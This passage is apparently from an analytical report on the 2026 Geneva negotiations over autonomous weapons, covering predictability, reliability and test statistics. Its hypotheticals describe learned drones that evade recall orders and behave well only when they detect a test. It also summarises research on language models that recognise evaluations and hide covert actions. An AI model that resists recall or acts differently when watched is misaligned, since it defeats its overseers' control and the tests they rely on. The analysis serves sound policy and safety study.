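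The American replacement text would have had states conduct tests "to assess the reliability" of the weapons, including how they identify, select and engage targets. It omitted predictability, traceability and explainability. The August text says a state should ensure that the weapon has reliability and these other properties, whereas under the American text the state should test for reliability and ensure that people can understand and use the weapon in compliance with the rules on attack.

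China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" and keep "reliable". It gave a different reason, that the text should respect each country's jurisdiction, national circumstances and military context and avoid interfering in domestic affairs. This paragraph seems unlikely to have interfered much. Under the wording read out in the debate, each state would have to satisfy itself about its own weapons, and other states would have no right to inspect them. China may have feared that shared technical standards would eventually lead to outside scrutiny, but it did not say so.

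These positions show that reliability was not the main problem. Russia left it out of its complaint. China, India, Israel and the Emirates were willing to keep it in some form, and the United States had put it in its own draft. It disappeared from the adopted elements along with the other three requirements, likely in part because it shared a sentence with them and some of those states would not accept them.

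As a compromise, the South Korean delegation suggested moving the requirements into a separate paragraph that would only encourage states to meet them, or ask states to "seek to ensure" that they did. This would have kept the requirements but weakened the verb, which was already only "should". Norway pointed out that "should" ought to reassure anyone worried about new obligations.

### Pakistan's argument that each requirement does separate work

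Many delegations, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Spain, said that the four requirements were essential. Pakistan gave the fullest reasons, and several later speakers simply referred back to its statement. Pakistan regarded the requirements as conditions for duties found elsewhere in the text. The steps of its argument are below, with the paragraph numbers of the August suggestions.

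1. People must determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it will comply with the law of war (paragraph 36).
2. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave, so it must be predictable.
3. Their determination means something only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently, so it must be reliable.
4. States must ensure that individuals are accountable (paragraph 44) and that investigations are effective (paragraph 47).
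5. Nobody can establish accountability or investigate properly after an attack unless traceability and explainability have been built into the weapon.

A text without the four requirements would therefore impose duties that people could not carry out. Pakistan called them the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

The chair adopted part of this reasoning shortly afterwards. Türkiye had argued that it was legally unsettled which individual bears criminal responsibility when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied that, as Pakistan had explained, this difficulty was "exactly why" the text had introduced terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability. The ICRC called all four "bridging concepts" that help users anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

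The steps concerning predictability and reliability are convincing, provided that both words allow for degrees. An artillery officer cannot know where every shell will land, but she knows roughly how widely they scatter. That is enough for her to decide, and she could not decide without it. Similarly, the patrol drone's operator does not need to know its exact route, but she does need to know whether it will return when she recalls it.

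The fifth step is too strong as Pakistan stated it, because investigators can often establish who was responsible without explaining the software. In the case of the swapped digits, the map reference that the operator entered would be enough. The step is much more convincing for the drone that avoids recalls, because everybody involved might have acted properly as far as their orders and settings show. Flight records would show that the drone kept losing radio contact behind ridges, but only some explanation of how it chose its routes would show that this was not a coincidence. That supports Pakistan's claim that traceability and explainability are different, and it counts against the British suggestion that explainability could stand for both.

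A more awkward objection to this argument is that if the duties of control and accountability already presuppose the four requirements, a state that accepts those duties has accepted the requirements too, and the sentence adds nothing. Otherwise, the sentence adds new requirements, which the United States and Türkiye wanted to avoid. The ICRC and Ireland had an answer in the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby-traps, which restates general rules in Article 3 and then adds prohibitions and restrictions specific to those weapons in Articles 4 to 7. Ireland noted that it even includes technical design specifications. An instrument can thus usefully spell out what a general duty requires for a particular weapon. However, the four words lacked the specific detail that makes the mines protocol useful in this way.

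The objection about definitions is strongest for "explainable". The term does not settle who must be able to understand the explanation or how complete it has to be, so a state could describe almost any weapon as explainable if an engineer somewhere could give some account of it. The law of war relies on other open terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, but these call for judgements about people that commanders and courts are used to making, while "explainable" calls for a judgement about software.

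Because the text said "should", these terms would not have bound anyone even if they had been defined. Their value would have been as a starting point for negotiators, which is how Ireland and Norway defended them, and for that purpose a vague word is better than none. Pakistan showed that the text needed the things these words refer to, but not that the words would have secured them.

### The revised draft and the deletion

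On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He told delegates that some of them saw the terms as neither agreed in the law of war nor commonly understood, while many considered them very important. He had therefore amended the text to clarify what the concepts meant and required in this context. The amendment restored "adequately" before "reliable", moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, and removed "explainable".

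Hardly anyone was fully satisfied when the group went through the text that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye welcomed the return of "adequately" but noted that the word no longer covered predictability, which had been Türkiye's concern. Chile, Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Stop Killer Robots regretted losing explainability, and Peru wanted the word back if the group reopened the sentence. The United States preferred to delete the whole sub-paragraph. It was willing to keep working on the concepts but expected this to take "quite a bit more work". Israel also supported deletion and now objected especially to "traceable".

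A speaker from Nottingham University, which attended as an observer, offered the definitions that Russia had said were missing. The speaker defined reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. Predictability means being able to anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions. Traceability means recording, retaining and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviours.

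The definitions are short and mostly clear, although "correct function" again raises the question of whether the standard is the reward that engineers wrote or the result they wanted. No state took up the definitions that afternoon. With about a day left, states may have thought that discussing all four could put the whole text at risk.

The United States also wanted the measures in this part of the text tied more clearly to compliance with the law of war, and Pakistan and Ireland were open to this. Switzerland was willing to study such wording but did not want it to exclude measures useful for other purposes. After several more speakers, the chair asked whether he could assume that nobody had a "magic solution", and set the sub-paragraph aside for further work.

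If Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts is right, none of the four words reached the adopted elements. The chair later described to the preparatory committee a demand for understanding that closely resembles the opening clause of the revised paragraph 39. That clause most probably survived and sub-paragraph (c) did not. In that case, "should", "adequately" and paragraph 39(c) are part of the last known compromise but not of the adopted text.

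The deletion may have removed less than it seems to. On 2 September a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued that the substance would be better spread through the text than listed as labels in one sentence. The speaker said the text already contained much of it, since a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the passages on testing and bias covered much of reliability, and the demand for understanding covered explainability.

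Traceability was the exception. The speaker proposed adding a sentence saying states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had worked. The revised draft instead shortened the paragraph where that sentence would have gone. The United Kingdom remarked that, without the references to investigation and reporting, the paragraph seemed to lack an object. Of the four requirements, traceability probably lost the most when sub-paragraph (c) was removed.

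### Learned systems in the debate

No speaker in the formal debates of 2 and 3 September connected the four requirements to a machine-learning system that competently works against what its users intend. Delegates may have done so in that week's evening consultations, which were open only to states parties.

Armenia came closest to addressing loss of control. It called the four requirements useful while discussing tests and safeguards against "malfunction and unintended outcomes". A drone that evades recalls produces an unintended outcome, but Armenia did not say which outcomes it had in mind, and pairing the phrase with "malfunction" suggests a weapon that breaks down. Italy hoped that explainability would help people find bias in a system. A system can learn bias from its data, and this could explain the tanker case, but bias is a poor description of a drone that recognises everything correctly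 and avoids its orders.

Türkiye and France did discuss learning systems, but as a reason to soften the requirements. They were right that some features of learned software make perfect predictability impossible, but neither noted that the same features also make unwanted behaviour harder to detect in advance. Türkiye added, in connection with the paragraphs on bias, that the text should not discourage AI models that can withstand jamming or a loss of communications. An army has good reason to want a drone that keeps operating when the enemy blocks its radio, but to its operator, such a drone could look very much like one that has learned to evade control.

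On both days, Russia proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report that mentions loss of control. The passage lists risks to consider when states design, develop, test and deploy these weapons, including unintended engagements, proliferation, acquisition by terrorists and the "risk of loss of control of the system". South Korea thought the passage could replace the final paragraph of the elements, on design and development. Russia did not explain what "loss of control" covered, so it could refer to hijacking or a failed radio link as easily as to the software's own behaviour. Russia also did not connect this risk to the requirements of predictability and explainability, which it objected to in the same debates.

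Despite the lack of any such discussion, the wording that delegates read out could cover misbehaviour, because it set no condition about causes. A drone that ignores recalls is unpredictable to its operator whether its receiver has failed or training has taught it to avoid the signal, and the August text would have applied in both cases. But no state said in these debates that it meant to include misbehaviour, and the only support in them for limiting the words to breakdowns and human mistakes is Armenia's passing reference to malfunction.

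## Predictability and the rule on effects that cannot be anticipated

The word "predictable" had apparently been removed from the text by the evening of 4 September, but a rule that depends on prediction probably remained. Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack, whereas the sentence containing the four requirements was only a recommendation. Paragraph 32 is also the provision most likely to cover a learned system that competently does something nobody wanted, because it applies regardless of why the effects cannot be anticipated. How much it covers depends on what counts as anticipating an effect, which the drafts did not specify.

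### What a prediction has to specify

Whether a weapon is predictable depends on what someone wants to predict, who is predicting it, under what conditions, and in how much detail.

A prediction may concern the weapon's operation or its effects, which also depend on its surroundings. Predictability depends on who is predicting, because a designer may know that a drone tends to lose radio contact behind ridges while its operator has never heard of the problem. It also depends on the conditions, because a drone may be dependable in the desert but not in snow. The level of detail matters too, since an operator may be confident that the drone will strike only radar vehicles in a certain valley without knowing which ones or when.

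People using an autonomous weapon cannot predict every individual target it will engage. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on 4 September the expert group's understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous when people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to engage. A rule that required people to predict every individual target would therefore ban practically all such weapons, so paragraph 32 makes sense only if it allows less specific predictions.

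In *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote that there was "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. In that study, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asked what level of predictability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given use, and distinguished technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability means that a system performs its task as well as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability means that people can anticipate its individual actions. The patrol drone would be technically predictable if it recognised radar vehicles as well in the field as on the test range. Its operator still could not say where it would fly or what it would strike, because that depends on what it finds on patrol.

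The definition that the Nottingham speaker offered the expert group covers what to predict and under which conditions, but not who must be able to predict it or in how much detail.

A short formula brings most of this together:

P(E ∈ S | C) = p

Here E is the effects of one use of the weapon, meaning everything it destroys and everyone it injures. S is a stated set of effects, for example "at least one radar vehicle destroyed and nothing else hit". The symbol ∈ means "belongs to". C is the conditions, such as the terrain, the weather, the traffic and the state of the radio link, and the vertical bar means "given". P is the probability, and p is its value, between 0 and 1. If the army could repeat the mission many times under conditions C, p would be the share of missions whose effects stayed within S.

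The formula leaves out the person predicting, who does not know p and has to estimate it. The weapon is predictable to her if her estimate is close to p and she has good grounds for it, so the same drone can be predictable to its designer but not to its operator. A predictable weapon is not necessarily acceptable. If everyone knows that p is 0.1, they can expect that the weapon may hit something else, but that does not make it acceptable to use.

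Enlarging S can also raise p. For example, the probability that a missile will land somewhere on the map is close to 1. A claim that a weapon is 99 per cent predictable therefore means nothing unless someone states both the set of effects and the conditions.

### A predictable total made up of wrong strikes

Suppose the patrol area contains 20 radar vehicles and 980 civilian trucks, and tests have shown that the drone's software classifies each kind correctly 98 per cent of the time. On average, the software will mark 19.6 radar vehicles (0.98 × 20) and 19.6 trucks (0.02 × 980) as targets. If the army sends enough drones to strike everything the software marks, half the strikes will hit civilian trucks.

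If the software's errors are independent of one another, the number of marked vehicles will average 39.2, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of about 4.4. The commander can therefore be confident about the total, but has no chance of sparing every truck.

| Stated set of effects (S) | Probability (p) |
|---|---|
| The software marks between 30 and 48 vehicles in total | About 97 per cent |
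| It marks at least 18 of the 20 radar vehicles | About 99 per cent |
| It marks no civilian truck | About 1 in 400 million |

All three rows describe the same software in the same place on the same day. A defence ministry could truthfully report the first two figures and call the weapon predictable, but a forecast of the total would do little to help a commander comply with the law of war, which protects particular trucks and the people in them. Not every mistaken strike violates the law, but a commander could hardly defend an attack in which she expected half the missiles to hit civilian trucks.

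The proportion of wrong strikes also depends on the mix of vehicles, even when the drone's technical performance stays the same. With 500 radar vehicles and 500 trucks, the same software would mark 490 radar vehicles and 10 trucks as targets, so only 2 per cent of the strikes would be wrong. A commander who knows the 98 per cent figure but not the mix of vehicles cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

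It is optimistic to assume that a learned system's errors are independent. Software trained only on desert and scrub may misclassify every snow-covered tanker in the same way. Even the total number of trucks it marks would then be unpredictable, because it might mark few in most weeks and nearly all of them in a week when it snows.

### The prohibition and the objections to it

The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires in the circumstances of their use. The chair's August suggestions did not change this paragraph. Because the rule refers to the circumstances, it applies to uses of a weapon more than to types of weapon. For example, a commander might lawfully use a drone over empty hills but break the rule by using it beside a village.

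"Anticipated and limited" most naturally means that people must be able both to anticipate a weapon's effects and to limit them. On this reading, an operator could not lawfully use a weapon if she knew exactly what it would do but had no means of confining it, or if she could confine it to one valley but had no idea what it would hit there.

The United States opposed the paragraph in the debate of 2 September (United Nations, 2026). It called the wording unclear and said the paragraph duplicated paragraph 35, under which people may use these weapons only in accordance with the law of war. The United States could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting, but did not want a new prohibition on something already prohibited.

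Israel took almost the opposite position, wanting to delete "anticipated" and keep "limited", following Article 51 of the First Additional Protocol, on protecting civilians from attack. It argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected collateral damage from the information reasonably available beforehand, but does not separately require that a weapon's effects can be anticipated. Israel said such a requirement would be impossible to implement because the unexpected often happens in battle.

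Israel thought the paragraph added too much. Austria agreed with the United States that it added nothing, but found it hard to see why anyone was concerned. It said the prohibition fully reflected existing obligations, had long been in the text and had not been questioned by any delegation. The American and Israeli statements seem to contradict the last point, since both countries said they were repeating earlier objections.

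Israel's fear that the rule would outlaw surprises seems exaggerated. The paragraph covers effects that people cannot anticipate, not those they merely failed to anticipate on the day, and it ties the required foresight to the law of war. Singapore had described that standard the previous day as "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the neighbouring paragraphs on human judgement, and Canada suggested referring there to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Adding "reasonably" to paragraph 32 as well would have met most of Israel's concern without removing the idea.

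But Israel did identify a real difference between trying to predict a weapon's effects and being able to. With an ordinary shell, an officer who tries will usually succeed, because the range tables give a usable answer. With a learned system, even a reasonable effort can fail. The patrol drone's operator might ask every expert she can reach how it behaves in snow and learn that nobody knows. If Israel thinks she may then attack because she made a reasonable effort, the word "anticipated" would close a serious gap. If it thinks she must hold fire because she cannot verify the target, the word only makes explicit what the law already requires, as Austria said.

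The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published before the session, called the prohibition essential. The ICRC argued that paragraph 32, together with the requirements in paragraph 39(c), puts the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Its delegation said on 1 September that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. To have that control, users must be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" the effects. The United Kingdom made a related point about Article 57 of the same protocol, which requires attackers to judge the expected effects and the anticipated military advantage.

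These arguments answer the American objection fairly well. Paragraph 35 would leave a commander to work out that she cannot weigh civilian harm she has no way of estimating. Paragraph 32 states this directly, and under it the first question is whether the weapon allows a forecast, and the second is whether she made a careful one. This clarification is useful even if it changes nobody's obligations, but it would be less useful if states then argued that the paragraph meant only what each of them already accepted.

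### What probably survived

The chair presented his revised draft on 3 September and described its main changes. The United Nations (2026) transcript records changes to many paragraphs but none to paragraph 32. The following evening, shortly before adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraphs that then used the word "must", including paragraph 32.

This is good evidence that the adopted elements include the rule, provided the paragraph had kept its number. It also suggests that the verb changed. Earlier versions began with "It is prohibited to use". On 2 September, Russia had asked to replace this with "must not be used" because it considered "prohibited" inappropriate in this part of the text. The change makes little difference, since both wordings forbid use.

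Russia had also wanted to add the 2019 passage that mentions loss of control to paragraph 32, which would have placed that risk beside the rule on effects nobody can anticipate. The proposal probably failed, since the passage refers to design and development, and the final text reportedly no longer mentions either.

It is less certain whether paragraph 32 still contains the word "anticipated". In the United Nations transcript, the chair's outline for the preparatory committee mentions prohibitions without listing them. His summary of the demand for understanding does include the word, so it probably remained at least in that part of the text. If Israel did get the change it wanted to paragraph 32, the remaining text would be close to Article 51, and the rule would apply only when people cannot limit the effects.

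If "must" only restates existing duties, as Türkiye reads it, the adopted rule covers no case that existing law doesn't already cover. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that after the November conference, the ICRC again urged states to agree on a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC evidently did not consider the rule, which is part of a non-binding text, a substitute for such an instrument.

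### Why the rule could cover misbehaviour

There is a good argument that paragraph 32, as worded in the July draft, covers misbehaviour. The rule applies when people cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances, whether because of a worn sensor, a missing instruction or a goal the software picked up in training. If the makers of a learned system do not know what it is pursuing, it may have effects that nobody can anticipate. In that case, using it would be unlawful even if every part worked and every operator followed the manual.

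The law already treats inaccurate rockets this way. The test is whether the crew can direct the rocket at a military objective, regardless of whether its scatter comes from a poor engine, a poor fin or the designer's deliberate choice of a cheap guidance system.

The rule ignores why a weapon behaved as it did, which is useful for learned systems because investigators may be unable to determine the cause. In the tanker case, nobody would have to decide whether the drone failed to recognise the vehicle or had learned the wrong goal. The rule would also apply before anyone was harmed, because it forbids using the weapon whatever the result.

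The law also requires that an operator be able to limit a weapon's effects. A drone that avoids recall orders may still pick its targets perfectly, so its operator can anticipate the kind of thing it will strike. But she has lost one way to stop an attack when refugees arrive. If only a recall could protect them, she cannot meet this requirement.

The argument is sound on the wording alone. Its weakness is that whether an effect "cannot be anticipated" depends on who is trying to anticipate it and what they know, and the drafts of paragraph 32 specify neither. A broken sensor and a hidden pattern of behavior in a weapon may both surprise the operator, but different people could have warned her in each case.

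### The tanker, the recall orders and the test

The rule works best in the tanker case. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that modern AI-powered weapons need distinct treatment, partly because they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. In the formula, the developers had grounds for their estimate of p when C was desert or scrub, but none when C was snow. An operator who knows this cannot anticipate what the drone will strike in snow. Under paragraph 32, she must either keep it grounded until someone has tested it in snow or send it only where there is nothing else it could hit.

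This works because snow is easy to see and the developers could have listed it as untested. Other unfamiliar conditions are harder to notice. If the software relies on the length of a vehicle and the height of the ground, the change that matters might be a new model of tanker or a depot built on a hill. People would not count either as a change in conditions, so an operator could compare the day's conditions with the test report, find no discrepancy and still have a badly mistaken estimate.

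The drone that has learned to avoid recall orders may still be highly predictable. If it always flies behind a ridge when a recall is likely, a designer who had noticed this could forecast its behaviour better than that of a drone with an unreliable radio. Once the commander knows too, she can treat the drone as a weapon that will keep attacking until its two hours are up. The law of war does not require every weapon to obey a recall. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell, and Singapore pointed out in the September debate that an air-defence system may face threats only seconds away, which leaves too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Under paragraph 32, the informed commander may therefore use the drone over deserted hills but not near a road where refugees might appear, and both results are sensible.

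The rule is difficult to apply when a commander does not know how unreliable the drone is. Suppose she believes it will return on 99 out of 100 recalls, but in hilly country it returns on only 30. She sincerely thinks she can anticipate and limit its effects. Whether she has broken the rule depends on how one interprets "cannot".

If the test were her own belief, every sincere mistake would excuse the use, and she would be legally safer the less she knew about the drone. If the test were whether anyone at all could have anticipated the effects, the rule would not cover the drone, because its misbehaviour is regular and its designers could have found it. The rule would then be weakest against the most consistent misbehaviour, which is absurd.

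A more plausible test is what the people responsible for using the weapon could reasonably have anticipated. The December draft supports this test in a separate measure, which recommends that states ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects. The statements by Israel, Singapore and Canada point towards the same standard. But this test helps the commander more than the refugees. If, according to the manual, the recall works, and no one has told her otherwise, she could reasonably rely on the recall, and she has probably not used a weapon whose effects she could not anticipate in the legal sense.

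The group of responsible people could be extended to everyone who decided that the army would use the drone, including those who bought and tested it. The state could then not rely on the commander's ignorance of something its own engineers could have discovered. This reading would bring the recall case within the rule, and it suits learned systems because people at the front seldom have the relevant knowledge. Paragraph 32 allows this reading, since it does not name who is responsible. The reading would still need some argument, because the December measure's reference to limits on targets, duration and area appears to be meant for commanders and operators.

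Even the wider reading does not help much with the drone that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the engineers did check it. Suppose the drone returned on 99 of every 100 recalls on the proving ground but returns on only 60 of every 100 over the front line. The engineers have measured p accurately, but for the wrong C, and they do not know that p is lower over the front line. Repeating the same tests would make them more confident but would not reveal the difference. Their belief and the commander's are both sincere and reasonable, so under a standard based on what people could reasonably have anticipated, the first use would probably not be a breach.

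A rule could demand more than a good test record. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the sense of the law on attacks, if nobody can explain its outcome. Paragraph 32 does not go that far. People can often anticipate what they cannot explain. A farmer can rely on a sheepdog without knowing how its brain works, and his confidence is justified because the dog has no reason to behave differently when he is checking. A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence when software may have learned to recognise a test, and only some knowledge of how the software decides would fill the gap. A state could accept that reasoning and conclude that it cannot anticipate the effects of any learned weapon it has only tested from the outside. That conclusion would forbid many weapons, and the governments that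 objected to the word "explainable" are unlikely to agree that they had accepted such a rule in different words.

The rule becomes more effective after the first failures. Once the army knows that the drone ignored recalls over the front line after obeying them on the range, the old test results no longer justify anyone's estimate of its effects, and a commander who sends it out again near civilians can no longer claim to anticipate them. This is true even if she doesn't know whether the radio or the training was to blame. But somebody first has to recognise that the gaps in radio contact were failed recalls.

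## Reliability, testing and legal review

A commander can rarely test a weapon herself, so what she anticipates depends largely on other people's test results. Those results mostly measure reliability. States in Geneva objected to this term less than to the other three, and engineers have a settled definition of it. But the definition leaves one part to be specified, and what a reliability rule covers depends on who specifies it.

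### The required function

Reliability is the probability that an item performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time:

R(t) = P(the item performs function F throughout time t | C)

C again stands for the conditions. Physical parts often fail at a roughly constant rate λ, which gives R(t) = e^(−λt). A sensor that fails on average once in 100 flight hours is about 98 per cent reliable over a two-hour patrol but only 82 per cent reliable over twenty hours, so a reliability figure means very little without the length of time it covers.

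Suppose an army flies two versions of the patrol drone on 1,000 missions each and sends an early recall on 100 of them. Both versions destroy a radar vehicle on 90 per cent of the missions they complete. One version always returns when recalled, while the other has learned to avoid recalls and returns only 30 times in 100.

| Required function | Drone that obeys recalls | Drone that avoids recalls |
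|---|---|---|
| Destroys a radar vehicle within two hours | 81.0 per cent | 87.3 per cent |
| Destroys a radar vehicle unless recalled, and comes home if recalled | 91.0 per cent | 84.0 per cent |

A purchasing office that specified only the shorter function would choose the drone that avoids recalls, and could truthfully call it the more reliable of the two. Even under the longer function, the average obscures poor performance on recalls, because the drone that scores 84 per cent overall returns on only 30 per cent of them.

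Misbehaviour therefore counts as unreliability only if the stated function excludes it. Armies decide much of what that function includes when they buy a weapon. A notice on the sessions page of UNODA (2026), for a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how people and machine will interact. A buyer could write "returns when recalled" into the contract then, although the drafts' sentence on reliability did not require it.

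A buyer also cannot list everything she does not want. Recall is an easy requirement to think of, but few people would think to specify that a planning assistant must not use another unit's account to change that unit's flight plans. An assistant that did this might still be perfectly reliable if judged by the schedules it produced.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose testers fly n missions and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the missions are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p, testers ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became less than 5 per cent likely:

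(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. One failure in those 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to support a claim of one in a million.

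Testing even the modest claim on a drone would take 3,000 two-hour patrols, or 6,000 flight hours, which is a strong reason to do most of the testing in simulation.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers who replay 3,000 missions over the same 30 landscapes may have little more than 30 independent trials, which support a limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 10. The test conditions must also match those of actual use, because 3,000 missions without a failure over desert don't show how the system will perform over snow. The software must stay the same after testing. Testers must also recognise failures when they see them, because a missed recall logged as a radio fault won't be counted as a failure.

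Finally, the weapon must behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Artillery fuses obviously do, so there is no need to write this requirement down for them.

### A weapon that recognises the test

The drone that behaves differently when it detects a test violates that last assumption, and an example with invented numbers shows how badly. Suppose the drone never misbehaves when it detects a test, misbehaves on 5 per cent of missions when it does not detect one, and fails to detect 2 per cent of tests. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

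There is about a 61 per cent chance (0.999^500) that 500 trials reveal no failures. By the 3/n rule, the testers would then report a failure rate below 0.6 per cent. Over the front line, where there is no test to detect, the failure rate is 5 per cent, more than eight times the upper limit they reported.

More testing would not correct the error. In 3,000 trials, the testers would probably see about three failures and report a rate near 1 in 1,000, which is accurate for the test range but fifty times too low for the front. The measured rate is the field rate multiplied by the share of tests that the drone fails to recognize as tests, and the testers cannot measure that share directly. If they do see a failure, they would learn more by investigating what was different about that run than by averaging it with the rest.

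Making the tests harder to recognise helps far more than repeating them. The drone is the same in every row below.

| Share of tests the drone fails to detect | Failure rate in tests | Chance that 500 trials reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 per cent | About 1 in 300,000 |

Ordinary products have also behaved differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The cars had passed laboratory tests for years, and researchers noticed the discrepancy only when they measured exhaust on the road.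 Volkswagen's engineers knew about the behaviour because they had written the software to produce it, but a learned system could behave this way without anyone knowing.

The evidence that learned systems recognise tests comes from language models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They trained OpenAI's models to reason about rules against such behaviour, and one model, o3, cut its rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

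The problem persisted in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported in the documentation for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that Apollo Research had found high levels of awareness of being tested in preliminary tests. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, by contrast, some agents may have taken real people for part of an exercise.

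This doesn't show that a drone's targeting software would do the same, but it does mean that a reviewer can't take the last assumption for granted with a weapon that uses machine learning, even though she can with a fuse.

### Failure rates in the protocols on mines and explosive remnants

The Technical Annex to the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines already sets numerical reliability limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, typically when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in at most 1 mine in 100 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

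States that could not comply immediately could defer these requirements for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland and the ICRC held up this protocol as a model in September 2026 but did not mention the figures. Few provisions better illustrate Ireland's point about technical design.

Protocol V, the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, encourages states to take preventive measures so that fewer unexploded munitions are left to endanger civilians. Its technical annex recommends production methods that aim for the greatest reliability, along with quality control and live-fire acceptance tests under a range of conditions. These measures are voluntary, and the annex sets no failure rate. The July 2026 draft's requirement that autonomous weapons be "adequately" reliable is much closer to Protocol V than to the mines protocol.

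A manufacturer can check the mine standard by activating 3,000 mines, waiting 120 days and counting how many still work. A mine passes if it no longer works, which leaves little room for dispute, and testing does not change how fast its battery runs down. Each mine also has its own battery and fuse, so 3,000 mines come close to 3,000 independent trials.

Testing the same number of units gives less evidence of reliability for a learned policy, the rule by which trained software chooses its actions. Three thousand drones would all carry copies of one policy, so testing 3,000 of them in the same valley would add little to testing one. Their failures would also happen together. If 1 mine in 1,000 stays live, that failure is isolated, but if 1 situation in 1,000 triggers the policy's unwanted behaviour, every drone in that situation may do the same thing at the same time.

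Failure rates measured in tests can be misleading even for simple munitions. Norwegian People's Aid reported in 2007 that an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism had failed about 10 per cent of the time in southern Lebanon, although tests had suggested a rate of around 1 per cent. Presumably test conditions were easier than those on the battlefield. Clearance teams could find the duds and correct the figure, but if an autonomous weapon failed to respond to recall commands, an army might blame bad radio reception for years.

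The mine standard may be more useful for the simple parts of an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS recommended that states ensure they can deactivate such weapons in time, or give them a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, but it set no figure. Negotiators could have added one, for example that no more than 1 drone in 1,000 may still be able to fire three hours after launch. Manufacturers could test this by counting the drones that can still fire, provided that a simple timer cuts power to the weapon and the learned software cannot affect the timer. Such a rule would not ensure that a drone responds to a recall, but it would limit how long an unresponsive drone could still fire, and nobody would need to understand how the software makes decisions.

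### The dispute over realistic simulations

The Geneva drafts called for testing but did not specify how much or to what standard. The December version called for testing and evaluation of the weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By July, according to the ICRC's August working paper, the text referred to "realistic and variable" environments.

The chair removed both adjectives in his August suggestions. On 2 September he told delegates that the wording had changed to limit testing to simulations, so that no battleground would become a testing ground. He also said it was unclear what made a simulation realistic. Brazil would have preferred to keep "realistic" but could accept the change. It warned against any further edit that might suggest testing in real operations.

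Several delegations wanted the word "realistic" restored. Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine that they should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Ireland thought purely virtual simulations would not be enough. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security regretted the loss of "variable" more than the loss of "realistic". Without "variable", a state could test a weapon in only a few environments, unlike those in which it would use it, which is how the tanker case came about.

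The United Kingdom, by contrast, asked for simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish a weapon's performance. This is reasonable for a simple weapon that a crew can fire a few thousand times on a range, but less so for the patrol drone, which would need 6,000 flight hours to test without simulations.

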